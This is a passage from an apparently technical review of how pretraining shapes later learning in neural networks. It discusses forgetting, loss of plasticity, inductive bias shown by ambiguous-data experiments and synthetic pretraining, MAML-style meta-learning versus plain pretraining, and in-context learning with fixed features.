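They pretrained a model with 60 million weights on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned it on computer code. At the same loss on the code, fine-tuning raised the loss on web text by about 0.5 after ordinary pretraining and by about 0.1 after pretraining with SAM. SAM's advantage grew with the number of pretraining tokens. It remained when the two models were equally good before fine-tuning, so it did not come only from SAM slowing pretraining down. Higher learning rates and a shorter final period of falling learning rate also helped, though they sometimes made the model slightly worse before fine-tuning.

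Watts and colleagues also trained OLMo-2-1B with SAM for 50 billion tokens, after it had trained on 4 trillion. This reduced forgetting by 31% when they fine-tuned the model on mathematics. The result suggests that heavy pretraining doesn't have to make a model this fragile, but their main comparisons hold the loss on the new task equal, so they don't show that the model learns the task better.

### Networks that stop learning

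Long training can also cause the opposite problem, in which new data change a network too little. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a convolutional network on a long series of tasks. In each task, the network learned to tell two ImageNet classes apart, such as cats and houses. It trained for 250 epochs on each task, with 1,200 training images and 200 test images per task. The researchers reset the weights leading into the output at the start of each task but kept the rest of the network. The tasks were equally difficult on average, so any trend in accuracy across tasks reflects a change in the network's ability to learn.

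On early tasks the network reached up to 88% accuracy. With some learning rates, accuracy rose over the first tasks, as one would expect if earlier training had given the network a more useful bias. But it later fell at every reported learning rate, and by the 2,000th task the network did about as well as a linear classifier, or worse. This decline in a network's ability to learn new data after earlier training is called loss of plasticity.

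In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, adding five classes at a time and keeping all the images from earlier classes available. At each stage, they compared it with a new network trained on the same images. Earlier training helped at first but began to hurt after about 40 classes. With all 100 classes, the old network was 5% less accurate than the new one.

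Inside the failing networks, many neurons had become almost inactive, others duplicated one another, and the weights had often grown large. Inactive ReLU neurons pass on no signal and receive no gradient, so training can't easily revive them. The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one operation to ordinary training. It keeps a running score of each hidden neuron's usefulness, based on

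size of the neuron's output × total size of its outgoing weights

and occasionally replaces the neuron with the lowest score. The replacement gets new random incoming weights. Its outgoing weights start at zero, so it doesn't disturb what the network already computes, and for a set number of steps it is safe from being replaced in turn. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, this meant replacing about one neuron every 200 steps in a layer of 512. That was enough to remove the loss of plasticity altogether.

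Two simpler methods, a penalty on large weights and a version of shrink and perturb, also kept the network learning through at least 5,000 of the two-class tasks. Adam, dropout (which switches off random neurons during training) and normalisation, all common in modern networks, made the problem worse. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) reports that deep linear networks do not lose plasticity, and attributes the loss to the nonlinear parts of a network. This fits the observation of inactive ReLU neurons, since a linear network has no neurons that can become inactive.

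These experiments provide little direct evidence about language models. They used small networks and switched abruptly between hundreds or thousands of tasks, and Dohare and colleagues note that loss of plasticity may not occur with only a few tasks. A language model pretrains on one broad mixture of text and then usually goes through only a few stages of fine-tuning. The overtrained language models were also too easy to change, whereas the networks in these experiments had become too hard to change, so a remedy for one problem may not help with the other.

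### What decides whether pretraining helps

Whether pretraining helps depends on both the amount of task data and its similarity to the pretraining data. Ash and Adams trained a ResNet-18 on one image dataset and then on varying fractions of another. Pretraining often helped when the fraction was small, but as it grew, starting from random weights often became better beyond some point. That point depended on the network and the data, and the researchers could not predict it. For some dissimilar pairs of datasets, random weights were better at every fraction. Shrink and perturb did about as well as the better of the two options throughout, so the harm from pretraining came at least partly from the state of the starting weights, not only from a lack of shared features.

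How similar two tasks are depends on what they require as well as on their data. ImageNet and COCO both consist of ordinary photographs, but classifying a photograph doesn't require knowing exactly where an object is. Kaiming He and colleagues found that pretraining helped least on tasks that required precise locations. When a predicted box had to match the object closely to count as correct, networks trained from random weights finished about one point ahead of pretrained ones. They also caught up with pretrained networks much sooner when the task was to mark the positions of people's joints. Likewise, in the diagonal network discussed earlier, a preference for old inputs helps only if the new task depends on them.

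Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) estimated how much each type of scan helps with each other type and used the estimates to divide a fixed pretraining budget. With a budget of 50,000, the average loss was 0.045, compared with 0.080 when the division ignored transfer between types. These are pretraining losses, so they show the value of choosing related data but don't measure how much a later task would gain.

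The effect of pretraining length probably depends on the size of the model. At 3 trillion tokens, OLMo-1B had been trained on about 3,000 tokens per weight, and the model with 7 billion weights on only about 430. The small models that Springer and colleagues trained for longest had reached more than 1,400. Llama-3-8B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, is at about 1,900, a ratio at which problems could appear. But the ratio alone can't predict problems, since the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser also affect how fragile a model becomes.

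How much a checkpoint learns from the same task data also depends on how it is fine-tuned. Rofin and colleagues found that, among models fine-tuned to the same training loss, those with lower learning rates forgot less of what they had learned before. But Springer and colleagues found that too low a rate can keep the model from learning the new task well.

Mixing general data back into fine-tuning can improve performance on the new task itself. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) kept the total number of training steps constant and moved some of the general data from the first stage to the second, alongside the task data. With the best mixture, the task data were as effective as 1.87 times as much task data without replay for following instructions, 1.49 times as much for mathematics and 1.09 times as much for code. A comparison between short and long pretraining can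 therefore depend on the fine-tuning method, since a method that suits one checkpoint may put another at a disadvantage.

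## Is it a changed bias or knowledge already acquired?

A pretrained network may learn more from the same task data because it already has relevant knowledge, such as what a car looks like, or because it favors a different kind of rule. To tell these apart, researchers can fine-tune networks on data that fit two rules equally well and see which rule each network applies to new cases, or they can pretrain networks on data that contain no facts about the later task. Both kinds of experiment show that pretraining can change what a network learns from the same data, but also that bias and knowledge are hard to separate.

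### Training data that fit two rules

Training the photograph model on only a dog outdoors and a cat indoors was a test of this kind. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built similar tests for language by fine-tuning versions of the language model RoBERTa to sort sentences into two classes. The labels fitted both a grammatical rule and a superficial one.

In one task, the grammatical rule is that the main verb ends in "-ing", and the superficial rule is that the sentence contains the word "the". The network trains on pairs such as:

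- "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase" (label 1)
- "These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase" (label 0)

Both rules give the right labels. Looking for "-ing" anywhere in the sentence would not work, because the second sentence has it in "destroying", which isn't the main verb. The network then labels sentences on which the rules disagree. "These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children" has a main verb in "-ing" but no "the", so a network that labels it 1 has learned the grammatical rule.

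Warstadt and colleagues scored each network from −1, if it always followed the superficial rule, to 1, if it always followed the grammatical one. A network that followed the grammatical rule on 75% of the sentences in each class would score 0.5. They paired each of four grammatical features with each of five superficial ones, which made 20 tasks. They pretrained three networks on each of four amounts of text, from 1 million to 1 billion words, and compared them with the public RoBERTa-base, which had trained on about 30 billion.

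A network can only prefer a feature that it can detect, so the researchers first fine-tuned every network on unambiguous data for each feature. Most performed almost perfectly, even after pretraining on only 1 million words. However, networks with less than 100 million words of pretraining learned two of the grammatical features poorly. The researchers left the failed cases out of the comparison.

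On the ambiguous data, however, only RoBERTa-base showed a grammatical bias with any regularity, and even it often followed the superficial rule. Warstadt and colleagues measured how strong the superficial bias was in the other networks by replacing up to 1% of the training sentences with ones that fitted only the grammatical rule.

| Words of pretraining text | Share of counterexamples at which the grammatical rule began to win |
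|---|---|
| 1 million | no complete switch, even at 1% |
| 10 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | already partway there at 0% |

In a task that set irregular past-tense verbs against title case, RoBERTa-base needed 10 counterexamples among 10,000 sentences. The networks pretrained on 100 million or 1 billion words needed 100.

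This is good evidence of a changed bias. The class labels were arbitrary, so no pretraining text could have contained the answers, and the networks could already detect most of the features after very little pretraining. Further pretraining mainly made them more likely to use the grammatical ones. But the networks differed in more than the amount of text. Warstadt and colleagues chose the network size separately for each amount, and RoBERTa-base was also trained on news and web pages. The bias also depended on the pair of features. Most networks relied on grammar more than sentence length without any counterexamples, but they relied on title case much more than grammar.

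The unambiguous test shows that a network can learn a feature, but not how easily. The photograph model would learn to sort by animal if the labels left no alternative, but with ambiguous data it sorts by background. If earlier training had raised the eigenvalue of the animal pattern from 0.1 to 40, the same two examples would produce an output of −0.6 for a cat outdoors, and the model would sort by animal. Both versions have the feature, but they learn different rules because it is stronger in one than in the other. A similar change in strength could explain the results for RoBERTa, and it would count as a change in inductive bias.

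### Word order or sentence structure

Linguists have long used ambiguous data to test whether a learner relies on sentence structure or only on word order. In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned networks to turn statements into questions. The networks could learn to front the main clause's auxiliary or to front whichever auxiliary comes first. Both rules worked on the training examples, because the first auxiliary always belonged to the main clause. The rules give different results for "My unicorn that hasn't amused the yaks has eaten", where the structural rule moves "has" and the word-order rule moves "hasn't".

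A small transformer trained from scratch moved the correct auxiliary in 7% of English sentences of this kind and generally moved the first auxiliary in the rest. Three pretrained networks moved the correct one between 87% and 99% of the time, but a fourth, the multilingual mBART, averaged only 59%. The pretrained networks also did much better than the small transformer on passive sentences and in German.

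The pretrained networks were also much larger than the ones trained from scratch, so Mueller and colleagues randomised their weights and trained them again. At their best point in up to 500 epochs, these networks moved the correct English auxiliary no more than 50% of the time, which is about chance for a choice between two auxiliaries. Size alone therefore did not produce the structural rule. But the large random networks didn't follow the word-order rule consistently either, so pretraining can't be said to have reversed a clear preference for word order.

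To check whether the pretraining text had given the answer away, the researchers searched 118 million sentences from the text used to train mT5, one of the four networks. They found 13 adjacent pairs of a statement and its matching question, none of which distinguished between the rules. They estimate that all the English text mT5 was trained on contained about two pairs that did.

The pretrained network had probably seen many questions with the same structure as the correct answers, so it might instead have chosen whatever looked most like familiar English, without any preference for a structural way of transforming sentences. An experiment with passives counts against this. German passives, unlike English ones, require changes of case and a verb at the end. After learning the transformation only from English examples, mT5 moved the right noun in German sentences but otherwise followed the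 English steps, which gave ungrammatical German. A network that was merely reproducing familiar sentences should have produced more grammatical German.

*How to Plant Trees in Language Models* (2023) then asked which features of the architecture and the pretraining data lead to this bias. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) reports that the earlier paper found speech addressed to children gave networks a better bias for learning sentence structure than standard pretraining text did, so the type of text evidently matters as well as the amount.

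### Pretraining on brackets

Hu and colleagues trained a model with 160 million weights on about 30 million tokens of brackets and then on about 665 million tokens of web text. In the bracket strings, every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket later, and pairs may cross, as in "( [ ) ]". The strings contain no words or facts, but like sentences they have dependencies between distant symbols.

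Training first on strings of matched brackets lowered the model's loss on new text, and the controls rule out several simple explanations. Starting with random strings made the model worse, so not all extra training helps. Starting with the same number of steps on ordinary text helped less than brackets did, so the gain didn't come only from additional steps. Strings that had the same frequencies of single brackets, pairs or triples, but didn't follow the matching rule, also helped less. Too much training on brackets was harmful.

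The gain also appeared in a model with 1 billion weights. When trained on brackets first, it reached the same loss with 1.10 billion tokens that otherwise took 1.63 billion, or 33% fewer. Each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of text.

Hu and colleagues concluded that starting training with brackets gives a model a bias that helps with grammar. As support, they report better scores on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. Starting with ordinary text did not raise these scores.

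*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a much larger scale, with models of up to 7 billion weights and up to 100 billion tokens of text. Starting on brackets still raised the average score on ten benchmarks by at least 0.6 points in 9 of 12 combinations of model size and text mixture, whereas an equally long start on ordinary text made little difference. In one comparison, a model with 3 billion weights that started on brackets scored higher after 63 billion tokens than its counterpart without brackets did after 84 billion.

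The improvement in grammar mostly did not reappear. The gain on BLiMP exceeded its variation between checkpoints in only one of the 12 combinations. Training on brackets did improve the models' ability to predict a list of nouns that had appeared earlier in a text, and this gain exceeded its variation in seven combinations. Training on cellular automata, which have no grammar, helped about as much. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore attribute the benefit to finding information at specific earlier positions.

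I find their evidence against a grammatical bias weaker than their title suggests. BLiMP scores fluctuated so widely that a small real gain would be easy to miss. In one long run, the difference between the models went from +3.1 points at one checkpoint to −15.5 at another. Most configurations were also run only once.

Their alternative explanation has problems too. Hu and colleagues also trained the model on sequences that repeat, such as "123123". Predicting the second half requires finding specific earlier symbols, yet this training made the model worse at language, so learning to retrieve earlier symbols is evidently not enough to help.

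### Mathematics without facts and labels without a rule

In *LIME*, Wu, Rabe and colleagues (2021) tried to teach a network a bias for mathematical reasoning using data that contained no mathematics. Each example had a rule such as A∗A+B=C, a list of substitutions such as A→a, B→b and C→d+e, and the result, a∗a+b=d+e. The network received two of these and had to produce the third. The symbols were arbitrary strings, so the examples did not have to be true or even meaningful.

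Wu and colleagues took two precautions to keep the network from using stored facts. They chose new symbols for every example, so the network could not attach a fixed meaning to any of them. They also discarded the weights that represent individual symbols before fine-tuning. In a separate test, keeping those weights made almost no difference.

The network then trained on formal proofs. On a task that asks for a missing step in a proof, accuracy rose from 20.4% to 26.9%. An architecture designed for this task had reached only 22.8%, so in this case a bias learned from data worked better than one built in by hand. When the network had to produce a lemma it had not seen in training, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 29.8%. On a third proof task, the gain was only about two points.

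Pretraining on these tasks took about two hours on one graphics processor. Pretraining on translation from English to German used 40 times as much computation and reduced accuracy on missing proof steps to 17.2%. General practice with symbols therefore doesn't explain the gain. The gain could come from the more specific skill of copying an expression while replacing some of its symbols, which proofs often require. The researchers don't claim that the network learned the forms of reasoning that inspired the tasks.

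Jiang and colleagues, who introduced the recall test with brackets, also applied procedural pretraining to realistic data. Training first on 2 to 10 million tokens generated by simple algorithms let models reach the same loss with 55% of the original web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the informal mathematics. Pretraining on one kind of data can also help with another. *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* cites work in which pretraining on formal languages improved image networks and pretraining on music improved language models.

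*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that ordinary image networks can fit completely random labels perfectly, apparently by memorising them. Maennel and colleagues pretrained networks on random labels, then fine-tuned them on either real labels or a second set of random ones. When both sets are random, neither stage has a rule to learn, so any change in learning must come from something other than a learned rule. Pretraining could help or hurt later learning, depending on the training settings.

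Their control rules out knowledge of the labelling rule, but it doesn't rule out knowledge of the images, because both stages used images from the same collection. The alignment they found between the weights and the images can therefore change the bias without any knowledge of the target. Similarly, the two-layer linear network learns faster along directions to which its first layer responds strongly.

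### Weight sizes, circuits and preferences

Pretraining on artificial data might help merely because it gives the weights better sizes. The best evidence for this comes from *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks* (2022). It recorded the average and spread of each group of weights after artificial pretraining, then drew new random weights with the same averages and spreads. These random weights gave on average 39% of the benefit of pretraining on natural language, and on two language tasks they gave more than 70% of the benefit of the artificial pretraining. The paper's pretraining tasks included those from *LIME*.

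The shuffling test by Jiang and colleagues suggests the opposite, since weights of the right sizes in the wrong arrangement did much worse. But the test used very small transformers and tasks such as recall and addition. The two results are compatible if weight sizes account for much of the general gain on language tasks and little of the gain in specific skills. That would also fit Stern and colleagues' finding that better initial weights removed the advantage of training first on cellular automata. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test this possibility, because their models with and without brackets started from the same random weights.

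There is also evidence that networks reuse particular parts. After training a model on brackets, Hu and colleagues identified the half of its attention heads that mattered most for that task. (Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that pass information between positions.) They then trained the whole model on text and switched off the other half of the heads. The model predicted text and judged grammar better with the heads that had mattered for brackets than with a random half or with only the other half. It did better still with all its heads, so it also relied on parts that it had developed later.

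Jiang and colleagues isolated reusable parts by transferring some layers and resetting the rest. They pretrained a small transformer to remove duplicates from lists (the Set task), then trained it on the recall test. Transferring the whole network raised accuracy from 11% to only 19%, but transferring just the attention layers raised it to 89%, so the other layers must have learned something that interfered with recall. They also combined these attention layers with the other layers of a model trained on a cellular automaton. The combined network averaged 89% on four tasks, compared with 57% without pretraining.

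This casts doubt on another part of Yamaguchi and colleagues' explanation. Training on Set lowered their benchmark average by 7.2 points. They tentatively attribute this to Set not requiring a model to find specific earlier positions, but the attention layers trained on Set were excellent for recall. The harm may have come from the other layers or from the amount of training. Yamaguchi and colleagues used about a billion tokens of Set, while Jiang and colleagues got good results from a few million.

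All of these explanations are compatible with a change in inductive bias. In the diagonal linear network, the sizes of the weights alone determine which functions fine-tuning favours. An existing circuit can have a similar effect, because a function that uses it may require only small changes to the weights, while other functions require a new circuit. Either could cause a preference, but the preference only shows when several rules fit the data and the network learns one of them. Of the experiments described here, those by Warstadt, Mueller and their colleagues test for such a preference most directly. The experiments with artificial data mostly measure how well the network performs afterwards.

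### Can bias and knowledge be separated?

In principle they can't be fully separated, because a prior belief is both. Suppose a learner considers only two rules, one grammatical and one superficial, and allows a 10% chance that any label is wrong. Bayes' rule then gives

odds for the grammatical rule = prior odds × 9ⁿ

where n is the number of counterexamples to the superficial rule. Each one multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. Examples that fit both rules leave the odds unchanged, so fully ambiguous training data reveal the prior directly. If the prior odds are 1 to 81, the learner needs two counterexamples to reach even odds. If they are 1 to 729, it needs three. Networks don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, so one can't convert the counterexamples in the RoBERTa experiments into odds, but those experiments measure the same kind of thing.

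Prior odds alone are not enough to determine how a learner arrived at them. A learner with odds of 1 to 81 may have started there, or it may have started at 1 to 729 and already seen one counterexample. In the second case the odds reflect something it learned, but they affect what it learns next in the same way.

Researchers can still distinguish knowledge that answers one question from knowledge that helps with many. Knowing that a particular photograph shows a dog helps the network label that photograph, whereas knowing that labels tend to depend on the animal helps it classify even animals it has never had to classify before. The more rules an acquired preference helps the network learn, the more reasonable it is to call that preference a bias. This is a difference of degree, which researchers can measure by varying the later task.

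Researchers can test whether pretraining changed a network's inductive bias, rather than only supplying the answer, by training the network and a suitable control on the same task data, chosen to fit more than one rule. If the two networks generalize by different rules, pretraining has changed the bias, provided that the pretraining data did not contain the task's answers and that both networks can learn either rule when the data fit only that rule. The number of counterexamples needed to make the pretrained network switch rules measures the strength of the bias, and repeating the test with other pairs of rules measures its breadth.

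The bracket experiments have not yet met this standard. BLiMP measures which sentences a trained model assigns higher probability, and this depends on everything the model learned from both brackets and text. Researchers could test more directly whether brackets give a network a preference for grammatical rules by taking models trained with and without the bracket stage and fine-tuning them on the ambiguous tasks of Warstadt and colleagues.

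## Does ordinary training teach a network to learn?

Ordinary pretraining often makes later tasks easier to learn, but only as a side effect, because its loss depends on how well the network does its current task. Meta-learning directly optimizes how well the network learns later tasks. On standard image benchmarks, the two methods give similar results on average. Training on sequences can also produce a network that adapts to examples in its input while its weights stay fixed.

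### Two loops instead of one

In meta-learning, an inner loop learns one task from a few examples, and an outer loop changes the learner so that the inner loop will work better on other tasks. The best-known method is MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. It repeats four steps:

1. Draw several tasks from a large collection and take a few labelled examples from each.
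2. Starting from the shared weights θ, take a step of gradient descent on each task separately: θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ). Here Lᵢ is the loss on task i, and α sets the size of the step.
3. Measure the loss of each set of adapted weights, θᵢ′, on other examples from the same task.
4. Change the shared weights to reduce the total of these losses: θ ← θ − β∇Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ′). Here β is a second step size, and the gradient is taken with respect to θ.

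MAML then discards the adapted weights and starts again with new tasks. Ordinary pretraining on the same tasks would use

θ ← θ − β∇Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ)

MAML differs from pretraining only in measuring the loss after adaptation instead of before it. Two sets of weights with the same loss before adaptation are therefore equally good by the pretraining objective, even if one could learn a new task much faster than the other by gradient descent.

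In the two-weight network f(x) = uvx, two starting points can have the same pretraining loss but very different MAML losses. Suppose that half of the tasks have the target x and the other half have −x, and that each task supplies one example, at x = 1. The best single function for both targets is zero everywhere. The weights u = 0.1, v = 0 and u = 10, v = 0 both produce it, so their pretraining loss is the same. With a step size of α = 0.01, one step from u = 10 moves v to 0.1 or −0.1, depending on the label, and the output at x = 1 becomes exactly 1 or −1. From u = 0.1, one step gives an output of only 0.0001 or −0.0001. MAML therefore favours the starting point with a tangent kernel of 100 over the one with a kernel of 0.01.

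Finn and colleagues found a similar contrast with sine waves. In each task, a small network had to learn a wave with its own height and phase from a few points. After training with MAML, the network could adapt to a new wave from five points. Even when all the points lay in one half of the range, it could predict the wave in the other half. A network pretrained on the same collection of waves overfitted badly. Different waves require different outputs for the same input, so pretraining could at best teach the network their average, a single wave with a height of about 1.6.

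That comparison puts ordinary pretraining at a disadvantage, because nothing in the input identifies the wave. Photographs are more favourable, since dogs look similar in every task. The usual test with photographs uses miniImageNet, which has 100 classes of images. A network gets one or five labelled images from each of five new classes and must classify other images from those classes. MAML reached 48.7% accuracy with one image per class and 63.1% with five, compared with 28.9% and 49.8% for an earlier fine-tuning baseline.

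Computing MAML's outer gradient exactly requires second derivatives, because the adapted weights depend on a gradient. Leaving these out made the computation about a third faster and hardly changed the accuracy, which was 48.1% with one training example per class and 63.2% with five.

### Most of the benefit comes from reused features

MAML's starting weights could allow large, useful changes to the network's features in a few steps, or they could already contain features that suit new tasks. To find out which, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (*Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, 2019) trained a network with MAML on miniImageNet and then froze parts of it in the inner loop. The network had four convolutional layers and a final layer that turned their output into class scores.

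Freezing all four convolutional layers during adaptation lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 46.3% with one image per class and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. Even when these layers were free to change, adaptation hardly altered their activity. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, their activity before and after adaptation scored above 0.9, while the final layer's scored below 0.5. The final layer has to change because its first output may stand for dogs in one task and airplanes in the next.

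Raghu and colleagues then removed the inner loop from the convolutional layers during training as well. They call this method ANIL, for "almost no inner loop". Its accuracy was within two percentage points of MAML's on miniImageNet and slightly higher on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. In three simulated control tasks, such as making a robot run in a given direction, it did at least as well as MAML. The team also removed the final layer after training and classified each new image by how similar its features were to those of the labelled examples. This required no gradient descent on the new task and gave accuracies of 48.0% and 62.2% on miniImageNet.

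A network's inductive bias can change even if the network only reuses features. When only the final layer learns, the features are fixed, and so is the kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs as the dot product of their features. ANIL's outer loop trains those features, and therefore the kernel, so that the final layer learns well with them. The inner loop is then an ordinary learner that uses that kernel.

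The outer loop also made a difference to the quality of the features. Raghu and colleagues compared several ways of training the convolutional layers, always classifying new images by similarity afterwards. The results were:

| Training method | Accuracy, one image per class | Accuracy, five images per class |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 48.4% | 61.5% |
| Ordinary classification of all training classes | 39.7% | 54.4% |
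| No training (random features) | 32.9% | 43.2% |
| All tasks at once, with one shared final layer | 26.5% | 34.2% |

Training on all the tasks at once did worse than no training, probably because the tasks contradict each other, as the sine waves did. They number their classes differently, so the same kind of image gets different labels in different tasks. Ordinary classification, which avoids this problem, produced much better features, though they were still worse than MAML's.

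### Meta-learning against plain pretraining

Ordinary classification has done better in other experiments. *Benchmarking for Practice* (2025), a paper on identifying crops from satellite data, cites a 2020 study by Tian and colleagues in which a frozen pretrained network with a new final layer beat various meta-learning methods on photographs. The paper adds that it is still unclear when meta-learning should do better.

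Part of the disagreement comes from comparing methods that used different networks. In *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023) compared pretraining and meta-learning on 21 image benchmarks, using the same architecture and optimiser for both and training every network until it stopped improving. For new tasks, the pretrained network kept its features and learned only a new final layer.

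Miranda and colleagues also estimated how diverse each benchmark's tasks were, by measuring which weights of a separate, fixed network mattered most for each task and how much this differed between tasks. On low-diversity benchmarks, pretraining did better in 20 comparisons, MAML did better in 19 and one was a tie. On high-diversity benchmarks, MAML did better in 18, pretraining did better in 6 and 18 were ties. The researchers conclude that MAML works better when tasks are diverse and pretraining works better when they are similar.

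But the average differences were tiny. Miranda and colleagues found that, on average, pretraining led by 0.09 standard deviations of accuracy across tasks at low diversity, and MAML led by 0.11 at high diversity. If accuracies follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.1 means the better method would win on a randomly drawn pair of tasks about 53% of the time.

The gaps on individual benchmarks were far larger than that. Pretraining was ahead by more than a standard deviation on photographs of textures, and one version of MAML was ahead by as much on photographs of birds. Both benchmarks have low diversity, so diversity can't explain these gaps. Miranda and colleagues also found no significant difference for the language model GPT-2, but they report only one such comparison. Since MAML needs more memory and is harder to train at large scale, a tie favors ordinary pretraining in practice.

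Benchmarks like these also overstate how well either method prepares a network for unfamiliar tasks. The test classes are new, but they come from the same collection as the training classes, so a network tested on unseen species of birds may have trained on hundreds of photographs of other birds. *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego, 2026) measured the effect on eight datasets, using three methods that classify an image by comparing it with labelled examples. Earlier training on other classes from the same dataset raised accuracy by 33.4 points on average, compared with 23.8 points for training on a different dataset.

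More than two thirds of the average gain remained after a change of dataset, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the pretraining dataset. On one Omniglot task with 20 classes, accuracy ranged from 45.5% to 72.6% across seven sources of pretraining data. Pretraining on Omniglot itself gave 61.7%, less than the best of these sources.

Reusing features may also be the wrong strategy when the new tasks are very different. *Meta-ticket* (2022) cites results from BOIL, a variant of MAML in which the inner loop changes the feature layers and keeps the final layer fixed. BOIL did better than MAML and ANIL when the test tasks came from another dataset. An outer loop can evidently prepare a network to change its features quickly, even though standard MAML mostly doesn't.

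### Giving a network a chosen bias

Meta-learning has a clearer advantage when researchers know which bias they want. McCoy and Griffiths used MAML, a meta-learning algorithm, to give a network a preference for simple grammatical patterns (*Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, 2023; final version in *Nature Communications*, 2025).

McCoy and Griffiths started with a Bayesian model that builds artificial languages from a few basic operations, such as joining two strings or repeating one. Its prior gives a higher probability to languages that need fewer operations. For example, "one or more copies of AB" is a simple language that contains AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. They drew thousands of languages from this prior and used each as a task in MAML. The learner, a type of recurrent network called an LSTM, had to predict the next symbol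 in a string. They could have chosen a different bias by changing the prior.

They then tested the network on 56 new languages, with between 1 and 10,000 example strings. It learned from almost as few examples as a Bayesian learner designed for such languages. An LSTM with random initial weights needed about ten times as many as the Bayesian learner. Since the two LSTMs had the same architecture and learned each language by the same procedure, the difference came from their starting weights. The meta-trained network also learned from 8.5 million words of parents' speech to children, a task too large for the Bayesian learner, and handled some aspects of English grammar better than the standard LSTM did. The method worked less well with transformers.

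*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) disputes that this procedure, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), installs a prior. A Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the data throughout learning, whereas MAML only sets the network's starting weights and leaves the loss used in later training unchanged. McCoy and Griffiths trained on each small language sample for only 6 to 15 epochs. When Well and colleagues continued for 55 epochs, the network's error on new strings rose as its training error fell.

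They also object that the test checks only the 25 most frequent strings of each language. Every string in one of the languages is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings, the longest of which had 16 As, the network got a perfect score on the original test. But it predicted the end of the string correctly only for strings with up to 38 As, and training on 100,000 strings raised this limit only to 45. The Bayesian learner had found the exact rule, which works for any length.

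The objection about the word "prior" matters little here, because starting weights that change which function a network learns from the same examples are an inductive bias by the definition used so far. The objections about performance are more serious, because the installed bias is weaker than the Bayesian one and long training can override it. Even so, the network handled strings much longer than any it had trained on. In this language, only about one string in five million has more than 38 As, so ordinary samples would almost never reveal the failure.

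### Learning from examples in the input

A language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. If the prompt contains several English words with their French translations and then one more English word, the model will usually translate it. The model's weights stay the same, and the examples affect the answer only as part of the input.

A model that takes in a small data set from its prompt and returns predictions for new cases contains a learning procedure. Training produced this procedure without anyone programming it, so training acts as the outer loop and reading the prompt acts as the inner loop. Ordinary next-word prediction rewards this kind of learning because later words in a document are easier to predict if the model has picked up the subject, names and style from earlier ones. Pretraining does not, however, take account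 of how well gradient descent will later change the weights.

In-context learning also differs from a changed bias in the weights. A changed bias affects what gradient descent learns from new data, and what it learns stays in the weights, whereas what a model learns in context is lost once the prompt is gone. In-context learning has its own inductive bias, such as the preference for rough functions in the language model experiments described earlier, and this bias may differ from that of fine-tuning the same model.

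### In-context learning with fixed features

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, found that models whose features never change can still learn to learn from examples in their input.

In this set-up, each task is a linear rule, y = β · x, with a little noise. Each input contains L example pairs that follow the same rule, plus a new x, and the model has to predict the new y. The model is trained on a limited set of rules and tested on others.

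A model's success at this test is puzzling because the training loss favours a different solution. Suppose x is a single number and the training rules are y = x and y = 3x. A model sees the examples (1, 2.5) and (2, 5). A good general learner would infer a slope of about 2.5 and predict 7.5 for x = 3. But every training input followed one of the two rules, so the best strategy in training is to pick whichever fits better. If there is little noise, that rule is y = 3x, which gives a prediction of 9.

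Turnbull and Simon's explanation is that the general solution is a simpler version of the memorising one, so a model with a bias toward simple functions learns it earlier. If the training rules average out to zero, the general part is roughly

prediction = d ÷ (L + d + 1) × Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_new)

where d is the number of entries in x. Each example contributes its label, weighted by how similar its input is to the new one. Apart from the constant, this is exactly what a linear model would predict after one step of gradient descent on the L examples, starting with all its weights at zero. The formula multiplies one label by two inputs, so it is a polynomial of degree three. A fixed kernel can learn it just as it learns any other function. Memorising the training rules requires polynomials of higher degree, which the kernel learns much more slowly.

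The researchers first tested this with kernel regression on up to 50,000 inputs, with seven examples per input, five entries in each x and 16 training rules. The results closely matched their theory. They then trained networks with fixed random features on far more data. These networks first predicted from the average training rule, then learned to use the examples and did well on new rules. Error on new rules was lowest after roughly a million training inputs. It rose again beyond about ten million, as the networks began to memorise.

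In another experiment, Turnbull and Simon trained a network on only four rules, chosen to average to zero and vary equally in all directions, and it predicted new rules almost perfectly. With 96 examples per input, the network showed no sign of memorising the four rules even after a billion inputs. Its success therefore depended on how the training rules were distributed, and using many rules helps mainly by bringing that distribution closer to a bell curve.

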